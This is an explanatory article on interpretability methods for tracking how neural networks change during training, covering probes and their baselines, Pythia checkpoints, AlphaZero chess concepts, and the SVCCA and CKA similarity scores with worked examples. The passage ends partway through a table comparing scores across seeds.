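# Probes, representational similarity, learning coefficients and crosscoders as ways to track how a neural network develops

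## Training checkpoints and the questions asked of them

Researchers who study how a neural network develops save copies of it during training and measure each copy. Some use supervised probes, which test whether a small classifier can read a labelled property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal activity. Other methods don't need labels. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare the geometry of that activity. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the shape of the loss around the network's weights, and crosscoders follow individual learned features from copy to copy. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes developmental interpretability as the study of how a network's mechanisms form, change and stabilise, whereas most interpretability research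 analyses a finished model.

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations depend on the input.

At each training step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. The loss is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. Training loss is the average of these values over the training text, and test loss, or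 validation loss, is the average over text left out of training.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at a given training step. Researchers can use it to run the model as it was at that step and record its activations on any input. The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a study can time a change. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how versions of the language model BERT acquire syntax, ordinary BERT's use of short and long word sequences appeared to improve at the same time, but this may be because the checkpoints were far apart by that stage of training.

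Training also involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights, so a pattern from one run may be an accident of that run. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found largely consistent training. Only two of the fifty runs had unusual accuracy, and both had spikes in their loss. Individual answers were less stable than the averages. On multiple-choice questions, models with different seeds had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

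### What the loss curve leaves out

The simplest record of training is the loss curve, which plots the loss against the training step. For most runs it is smooth. Each point averages the loss over many predictions, so the curve is a poor way to detect specific changes. If a new skill cuts the loss from 5 to 1 on one token in a thousand, the average falls by only 0.004.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) makes this point about arithmetic, whose emergence would be tiny on the loss curve. Induction heads, the paper's own subject, are a rare exception. They are components of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that find an earlier occurrence of the present token and copy what followed it. They form within a short window of training, and their effect is broad enough to leave a visible bump in the loss.

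Many sudden changes can also add up to a smooth curve if they happen at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tested this idea on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped individual predictions by the shape of their loss curves, and the groups matched the positions of the digits. They then split each prediction's loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space. Grouping by these contributions also revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the undivided loss curves had not.

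A model can change considerably while its loss stays almost level. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to do linear regression from examples in its input. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, its test loss fell by 2.21 and its estimated LLC rose by 149. Between steps 126,000 and 320,000, the loss fell by only 0.05, but the LLC fell by 44, reflecting a considerable change in the loss landscape around the weights.

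Models with nearly equal loss can make different predictions. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took a checkpoint of a 77-million-parameter language model, applied a weight perturbation of size 0.00001, and continued training both the original and perturbed versions on identical data. After 200 steps, the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed in 35.7% of cases, though their validation losses were nearly the same. The effect depended on the checkpoint. A perturbation at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on a test of physical common sense but left accuracy at exactly 56.0%, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed no answers.

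A network can change internally well before its performance visibly improves, and can keep changing well after. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the first case in networks that learn modular arithmetic. Such a network soon fits its training examples but fails on new ones for a long time, until its test loss suddenly drops. Researchers call this grokking. Measurements inside the network show the general solution growing gradually while it still fails on new examples. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) reports the second case in OLMo-1B, an open language model. Its accuracy on a grammar test mostly levelled off after 33 billion training tokens, but its middle-layer activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

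Some sudden jumps in performance come from the choice of metric. Exact-match accuracy counts a nearly right answer as wrong, so it can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some of the abrupt new abilities reported in the literature, but not as a general account, because other researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, including the loss on individual examples.

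Apart from scientific curiosity, the main motive for this work is safety. Researchers hope to notice new capabilities as they form. Kendiukhov likens analysing a finished model to an autopsy and argues that monitoring during training would let developers intervene before unsafe behaviour takes hold. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for such early warning comes from retrospective studies, which found a mechanism in the finished model and then searched earlier checkpoints for its beginnings.

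### Representations as matrices

Most of the methods start from a representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines this as the activations of one layer over a fixed set of inputs, written as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's response to every input. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines the representation of a single neuron as such a column. The inputs must be the same at every checkpoint, since otherwise a difference between two matrices might come from the inputs.

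In this invented example of such matrices, a layer has two neurons, the inputs are four words, and each cell holds the activations of the first and second neuron.

| Input | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| dog | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| cats | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 8 |
| dogs | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 8 |

Each column of the table is one representation, a matrix of four rows and two columns. At step 1,000, the second neuron is active on plurals, and the rule "plural if the second activation exceeds 1" sorts all four words correctly. By step 2,000, the two neurons have swapped roles. The old rule now misclassifies "dog" as plural and "cats" as singular, but the same rule applied to the first neuron would sort every word correctly. The distances between the words have not changed, and "cat" is still 2 units from both "dog" and "cats". At step 3,000,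 the old rule works again, but the distances are different. "Cat" is still 2 units from "dog" but is now 8 from "cats", so the words are now separated mainly by grammatical number.

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons and rarely change so neatly, but the same difficulty arises. A direction that carries some information at one checkpoint may not carry it at another, which is why, as Barez and colleagues explain, a probe trained on one checkpoint tends to perform worse on others.

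### Four separate questions

"Has the network changed?" can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own method:

- Is a named property decodable? Researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression on frozen activations, and check whether it predicts the property better than suitable baselines.
- Has a layer's geometry changed? Researchers use SVCCA or CKA to score how similar the layer's representations are at two checkpoints.
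- Has the loss landscape around the weights changed shape? Researchers estimate the LLC, which is lower where the weights have more freedom to vary without changing the loss.
- Which features are present? Researchers train a crosscoder on several checkpoints at once to find features, meaning directions in activation space that are active on a recognisable kind of input, and to see how strong each one is at each checkpoint.

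The answers to these questions can differ without contradicting each other. In the table of words, plurality is decodable at all three steps, yet the geometry changes between steps 2,000 and 3,000. A layer's geometry can change for reasons unrelated to the property a researcher probes. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models can also behave alike while using dissimilar representations, so similar outputs don't establish that the representations are similar. If the outputs differ, however, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

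The loss landscape assigns a loss to every possible setting of the weights, as a map assigns a height to every point. A checkpoint is one point in this landscape. Its activations describe the network only at that point, while the LLC depends on the points nearby. If a network used two of its weights only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would not change the loss. This freedom to change the weights without changing the loss is called degeneracy. Two checkpoints can have the same loss but very different amounts of degeneracy.

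A crosscoder provides detail that a single score for a whole layer cannot. Bayazit and colleagues use one because accuracy curves and overall measures of change in activations or weights show when a model changes, but not which concepts it has acquired.

### What "label-free" means

SVCCA, CKA, the LLC and crosscoders are label-free methods, meaning they do not need annotations of the property of interest. Researchers can compare two checkpoints with CKA without marking which inputs are plural or which sentences are grammatical. A label-free method may still use the labels the network was trained on, as when an estimate of an image classifier's LLC uses the loss computed from the labels of its training images.

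Kangaslahti and colleagues contrast top-down studies, in which researchers pick a skill and look for the moment it appears, with bottom-up studies, in which they look for change first and then try to work out what changed. The bottom-up approach is attractive because researchers need not guess in advance what the network will learn. Top-down studies can find only what someone thought to look for, and some of their most precise tools also require a detailed understanding of the finished mechanism, as the measurements of hidden progress in grokking did.

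Label-free methods still require someone to choose the layer, the inputs and the checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints partly by accuracy on subject–verb agreement tests, which have right and wrong answers. They then picked the crosscoder features that mattered most for the tests, read the passages on which each feature was most active, and wrote down what it seemed to detect.

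The LLC gives one number per checkpoint, so it leaves even more to interpret. Hoogland and colleagues call it an "unsupervised" alternative to task-specific measures, and add that a detected change still needs an explanation. They used the LLC curve alone to divide the training of two small transformers into five stages each, then tried to explain the stages with measurements designed for each task. They found no significant change in structure or behaviour in the last stage of either model. Their measurements may have missed a change, or there may have been little to find, and they could not determine which from the LLC.

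### The Pythia models

This research depends on checkpoints, but most developers publish few or none. Many studies therefore use Pythia, a public suite of language models built for research on training (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The research organisation EleutherAI led the work. The original suite has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so a difference between a small model and a large one at the same step cannot come from their training data.

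Every model has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps through the final step, 143,000. Some papers measure training in steps and others in tokens. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so 1,000 steps are roughly 2 billion tokens, and a full run is about 300 billion. In the comparison by Biderman and colleagues, the suite with the next most checkpoints had 30 per model.

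The close spacing of the early checkpoints is useful because a model can improve quickly at the start of training. Bayazit and colleagues found that the one-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. This rise took place roughly between steps 60 and 2,000, in the first 1.5% of the run. A checkpoint every 1,000 steps would have captured only one or two points of it.

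Pythia has since grown to ten sizes, the smallest with 14 million parameters. The original suite has only one run for each size and version of the data, so a general pattern can't be distinguished from an effect of the random seed. Van der Wal and colleagues' PolyPythias add nine more seeds for each of five sizes, about 7,000 new checkpoints in all. To limit the compute needed for so many runs, they stopped at 410 million parameters, so the consistency they found across seeds remains untested in the larger Pythia models.

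## Probing a property at every checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to know when a language model starts to represent the difference between morally loaded sentences and neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used probes to study this in OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers. The procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a property and label some inputs. Reblitz-Richardson used 240 pairs of sentences differing in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".
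2. Load a checkpoint and freeze its weights, so that training the probe cannot alter the model.
3. Run the model on the inputs and record one layer's activations. In this study, each row of the representation was an average over the tokens of a sentence.
4. Train a linear classifier on some of the rows.
5. Measure its accuracy on the rest.
6. Repeat for every layer and checkpoint. With 16 layers and 37 checkpoints, this takes 592 probes.

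The usual classifier is logistic regression. For input $i$ with activations $h_i$, it computes a score $w \cdot h_i + b$, where $w$ has one weight per neuron and $b$ is a constant, and turns the score into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it does not. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl( y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i) \bigr) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

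The sum is the average negative log-probability of the correct labels, the same kind of loss used to train language models. The last term penalises large weights to limit overfitting, and some studies, including Reblitz-Richardson's, leave it out. The probe predicts that the property is present when the score is above zero, so its decision boundary is flat and $w$ is perpendicular to it.

In OLMo-2 1B, average accuracy across the layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed level through step 36,000, the last checkpoint in the series. A representation can keep changing while probe accuracy stays level. Reblitz-Richardson also fine-tuned models on three different sets of texts and got nearly identical probe accuracies, between 74% and 75%. But adding noise to the activations made the probes on one model fail at lower noise levels than those on the other two.

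### Refit and fixed probes

At each new checkpoint, researchers can train a new probe, called a refit probe, or reuse a fixed probe, which keeps the weights it learned at one checkpoint. Some papers call fixed probes frozen. The two methods can give very different curves. This table gives new activations for the earlier example of four words and two neurons.

| Input | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
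| cat | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| dog | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| cats | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| dogs | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |

At step 1,000, the first neuron is positive for plurals and the second is positive for dogs. A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$ sorts all four words correctly by number. Between the two checkpoints, every point rotates by 90 degrees, from $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, so the plural direction becomes $(0, 1)$. A refit probe learns the new direction and stays at 100% accuracy. The fixed probe still depends on the first neuron, which is now positive for "cat" and "cats". It gets "dog" and "cats" right and the other two wrong, so its accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance.

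The refit probe tests whether any linear rule can recover the property from a checkpoint, while the fixed probe tests whether one particular rule still works. If only the fixed probe's accuracy falls, the property is still decodable but its encoding has changed. However, fixed-probe accuracy is a poor measure of how far a direction has turned. In the example, it would stay at 100% for any turn below 45 degrees and then drop abruptly to 50%.

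*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared both kinds of probe on a version of OLMo 3 7B during reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting words and asked which task went with one of the names. The probes predicted that task from the activations. The accuracy of a fixed probe, trained on the base model, fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of refit probes fell only to 79.2%. A researcher using only the fixed probe might have concluded that the model had lost about twice as much information as the refit probes suggest. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the two figures do not cleanly separate a turned representation from lost information.

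A fixed probe also goes out of date faster at some positions in the text than at others. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. At the positions of the text under judgment, probes trained on one version worked almost as well on the other. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, they transferred less well the deeper the layer. Probes trained and tested on the same version could still decode the information there, though less well after post-training in four of the six model families.

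Some fixed probes still work long after the checkpoint they were trained on. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's benchmark performance. One trained at step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Fixed probes from the start of training are riskier, since crosscoders show that feature directions turn early in Pythia's training.

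### Baselines

High probe accuracy does not show that the network learned the property, because even random weights carry information about the input from layer to layer, and a probe can use it. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) therefore recommends using random features as a baseline for trained networks.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model during one of nine sentences, then trained a probe to predict which sentence it was. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The probe reached 98.3% accuracy once the model had been trained on 8.4 billion tokens, but it already reached 37.2% on the untrained network, so only the difference can be due to training.

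Rubin and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels, and these scored 11.3% on the untrained network. Shuffling breaks the link between inputs and labels, so a score well above chance would have suggested a flaw in the test, such as training examples leaking into the test set.

Many probing datasets contain the same words in training and testing, so a probe can do well by memorising a label for each word. Shuffling the label of every example does not show how much a probe can memorise in this way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for it with a control task, which gives each distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the control task has a selectivity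 of only 5 points, so memorisation could explain most of its success.

Selectivity can change the interpretation of a training curve. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for word identity, such as "walked" being a form of "walk". Accuracy tended to fall during training while selectivity gradually rose, so accuracy on the control task must have fallen faster than accuracy on the real one. Accuracy alone would suggest that the models were losing the information. Probes for inflection, such as tense and number, were accurate from the earliest checkpoints, and their selectivity settled soon afterwards.

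Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity can rise during training just because words become harder to memorise from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language much, since a word such as "love" would have to be always a noun or always a verb.

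A large enough probe could compute the property itself from activations that hold little more than the identity of the words. Li and Subramani compared linear probes with small two-layer probes. The two-layer probes were more accurate at identifying words but less selective, which suggests that some of their extra accuracy came from memorisation. Linear probes are safer, though they miss information that the network being probed encodes nonlinearly.

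Description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representation, takes capacity into account more directly. Without a probe, 1,000 evenly split yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits. In one version, the sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. If the probe learns the rule from 50 examples, the remaining labels take very few bits, but if it needs 900, the total stays high, even if its final accuracy is the same.

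### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021; published in PNAS in 2022) tested whether the program's network still came to represent concepts that human players use.

The researchers trained the network for a million steps. At many checkpoints, they probed the 16,384 activations that each of its 20 blocks of layers outputs. Computer programs supplied the labels. Some labels came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up scores for things like material, mobility and king safety. The researchers wrote programs to label 116 more concepts, including forks and pins.

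The positions came from 100,000 games in a chess archive. For concepts with a numerical value, the team used 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the two classes, which left at least 50,363 training positions per concept. They used the same positions at every checkpoint, so changes in AlphaZero's own games could not affect the results.

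The probes were linear, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes most of them to zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |w_k| + \lambda |b|$$

Here $z_n$ is the block's activations for position $n$, and $c_n$ is the concept's value. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues turned the score into a probability but kept the squared error. They reported $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average, and a rescaled accuracy for yes-or-no concepts. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board input and on random target numbers.

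Many concepts became easier to predict starting around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Stockfish's total score was hard to predict until step 16,000. By step 64,000, $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 at the tenth block, and it levelled off around step 128,000. A second training run gave similar results.

Accuracy also varied with depth. Accuracy at predicting whether the opponent threatened checkmate rose from block to block, which suggests that the network computes something about its opponent's next move. Accuracy for threats in general and for the difference in piece counts peaked in an early block of the trained network and then dropped sharply. Later blocks may discard this information after using it, or encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. Some concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop, never became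 easy to predict.

In all 12 extreme cases where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can search to the end of an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation function has less need to account for a capture halfway through. These errors probably reflect a real difference between the two programs.

Low scores are harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues point out that the penalty on weights can lower the scores of concepts whose information is spread across the chessboard, and that no value of $r^2$ marks the point where a network begins to represent a concept. A high score doesn't prove that the network represents the concept either, because the network may represent something that accompanies it.

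### Truth in Pythia

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, applied the method to 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They built prompts from four factual statements in which the statements before the last were either all true or all false. At each checkpoint, they measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly and trained a probe to tell the true contexts from the false ones. These are some of their results:

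| Step | Correct completions | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 120,000 | 84.2% | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The same researchers had seen two distinct phases in a small transformer trained on artificial facts. The network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500. In Pythia, the two phases overlapped. Probe AUC was already above chance at step 3,000, when the model completed only a quarter of the statements correctly, and both measures kept rising. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap in Pythia because new facts appear throughout its training.

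They call this analysis preliminary, and it has no shuffled-label control. The untrained model's AUC of 0.383 is well below chance, so the estimates are probably noisy, and the dip at step 130,000 may mean nothing. The overall rise is much larger than these irregularities. The model's behaviour also changed. It became less certain of the last word after false statements than after true ones, and this gap in entropy (a measure of uncertainty) grew from 0.001 to 0.518.

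### Decodable and used

A probe's strength is that it tests for a named property at a given layer and training step. This makes probes a useful reference for other methods, and researchers have tested SVCCA against them on a language model. But probing is top-down, so it can find only what someone has labelled.

The labels may also capture something simpler than the researcher intended. Reblitz-Richardson's first moral probe began to succeed at step 1,000, but it could do so by recognising words such as "betrayed". Probes began to succeed around step 5,000 on a harder set of sentences, in which the moral meaning depended on context, such as lying to protect someone or lying to humiliate them. To check that these probes had not just learned individual words, Reblitz-Richardson trained them on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words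 in the other three.

A decodable property may also have no effect on the model's output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open. They could decode nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that the probe used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link reduced it by about one point.

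Even this doesn't show that the models ignored depth. Sharma and colleagues also experimented on the vectors that determine where attention goes, and the results indicated that depth information helps direct it. More generally, *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. The network may hold the same information elsewhere in its activations. One way to check is to train a new probe on what remains after the removal.

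A network can also depend on activations from which a probe recovers little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects, using patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the representation that corresponded to objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching them did not affect the answer.

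During training, a probe often succeeds long before the model does. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) found that probes could extract correct answers from small transformers at checkpoints where the models could not yet produce them. When Rubin and colleagues' probe reached 98.3%, the OLMo model was still at chance when asked which sentence they had altered. By the end of base training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

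When a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, the model has not necessarily lost the information on the way to the output, as Ravulapalli and Chadha show. On Pythia-1.4B, their probe found the right answer in 95.3% of the trials that the final model got wrong, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the tasks in the prompt. But a model's answer is only its highest-scoring option, and the other scores carry information too. For example, a model might always score answer A at 0, and score answer B at −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. It would always pick A, but you could tell from B's score which answer is right.

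They tested this possibility by training one decoder on the model's final activations and another on its scores for the candidate answers. They detected no difference between the two decoders on the final checkpoint's errors. This is weak evidence, since each decoder had only 20 training examples per answer and got less than a fifth of the errors right.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to test whether that direction can influence the output. At step 8,000 of Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha corrected 239 of 298 errors by steering towards the known right answer, but only 56 by steering towards the probe's answer. By step 143,000, steering towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors. Ravfogel and colleagues made correct completions more likely in Llama 3 8B by adding the direction from false to true statements. These experiments show that adding such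 directions changes the models' outputs, but without steering, the models may compute their answers in some other way.

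## How SVCCA and CKA score the similarity of two representations

In the first table of four words, the two neurons swapped roles between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The geometry stayed the same, but each neuron's activations at the two steps were uncorrelated. Comparing neurons one by one would therefore wrongly suggest a large change.

Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks from different seeds to fit the same simple functions. The most active neurons in the two networks responded quite differently across the inputs, but after the researchers aligned the two layers with SVCCA, the leading directions were almost identical. SVCCA and CKA both compare whole layers, so their scores don't depend on which neuron responds to what.

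### Invariance

A similarity score is invariant to a change if the change never alters the score. For a representation $X$, three kinds of change matter:

- A rotation, $XQ$, turns or reflects all the points together and preserves every distance. Swapping two neurons is one example.
- Uniform scaling, $cX$, multiplies every activation by the same number.
- An invertible linear map, $XA$, is any linear change that another linear map can undo. It can stretch one direction more than others, as when the plural direction stretched fourfold between steps 1,000 and 3,000 of the example.

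CKA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. Canonical correlation, on which SVCCA is based, is invariant to all invertible linear maps. The argument for this broader invariance is that the network can compute the same output after an invertible map $A$ is applied to the activations $X$. The next layer multiplies $X$ by its weights $W$, so if $X$ becomes $XA$ and $W$ becomes $A^{-1}W$, the product is still $XW$.

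Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, raise two objections to scores that are unchanged by invertible linear maps. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a map can turn practically any representation into any other, so the score is the same for all of them. A layer of 2,048 neurons would need more than 2,048 inputs before the score could detect any difference. Second, these scores ignore how much a representation varies along each direction relative to the others, which carries information. Networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions, and gradient descent tends to learn along such directions first.

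### SVCCA

To compute SVCCA for two representations $X$ and $Y$ of the same inputs:

1. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's average from it.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to each matrix. This finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The variance along a direction is proportional to its squared singular value.
3. Keep the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance. If the squared singular values are 70, 25, 4.5 and 0.5, the first three explain 99.5%, so only the last is dropped.
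4. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to what remains. CCA finds a weighted sum of the directions in $X$ and another in $Y$ whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the smaller set of directions runs out.
5. Average the correlations:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the correlation of the $i$th pair and $m$ is the number of directions in the smaller set.

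Raghu and colleagues drop the low-variance directions because they consider them mostly noise. In one test on an image classifier, they kept only the 25 leading SVCCA directions of a 512-neuron layer, and accuracy hardly changed. Because SVCCA drops the low-variance directions, it is invariant to an invertible map only if it keeps the same directions before and after the map is applied.

In the example, the plural direction holds 94% of the variance at step 3,000 and the direction separating cats from dogs holds the other 6%, so SVCCA keeps both. The fourfold stretch doesn't affect correlation, so each direction correlates perfectly with its counterpart at step 1,000 and the SVCCA score is 1.

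A plain average counts a direction with 2% of the variance as much as one with 50%. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which replaces it with a weighted average:

$$\rho_{PW} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

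The vector $h_i$ holds the values of the $i$th aligned direction across the inputs, and $x_j$ is the column of $X$ for neuron $j$. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the neurons' activity. If the correlations are 0.9 and 0.3 and their weights are 3 and 1, PWCCA is 0.75, while the plain average is 0.6. The weights come from only one of the two representations, so swapping $X$ and $Y$ can change the result. Using PWCCA, Morcos and colleagues found that networks that generalise converge to more similar representations than networks that memorise their training examples.

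### CKA

CKA takes a different route. It first measures how similar each pair of inputs is within one representation, then checks whether the other representation has the same pattern. For centred matrices, the usual linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. These are the words at steps 1,000 and 3,000 after centring:

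| Input | Step 1,000 ($X$) | Step 3,000 ($Y$) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | −1, −1 | −1, −4 |
| dog | 1, −1 | 1, −4 |
| cats | −1, 1 | −1, 4 |
| dogs | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |

The three products are

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix},\quad X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&64\end{pmatrix}$$

so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{4^2+16^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+64^2}} = \frac{272}{362.7} \approx 0.75$$

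Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the neurons only swapped roles, the same calculation gives exactly 1.

The comparison of pairs is easier to see in $XX^\top$, whose entries are the dot products between inputs. At step 1,000, the dot products of "cat" with "cat", "dog", "cats" and "dogs" are 2, 0, 0 and −2. At step 3,000, they are 17, 15, −15 and −17. So "cat" is unrelated to both "dog" and "cats" at step 1,000, but by step 3,000 it resembles "dog" and is nearly the opposite of "cats". CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two full lists of dot products. This equals the formula above because $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2$ is also the sum of the products of matching entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$.

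Kornblith and colleagues relate CKA to CCA by writing both in terms of the directions from the singular value decomposition. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the unit vectors of the two representations' directions across the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ their squared singular values. The average squared correlation in CCA is

$$R^2_{CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$$

where $p$ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer, while

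$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

CKA therefore weights each overlap by the variance along both directions. It needs no cut-off, and swapping the two representations doesn't change the score. CKA can also replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, or kernel. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends on the distance between two inputs, and a small bandwidth makes it sensitive mainly to close neighbours.

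### Matching layers across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten convolutional networks (a common design for images) that differed only in their random seeds. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. They reasoned that a good score should be highest for the layer in the same position. They compared nine layers, leaving out the output layer, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

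| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 9.9–15.1% | 75.9–90.8% |
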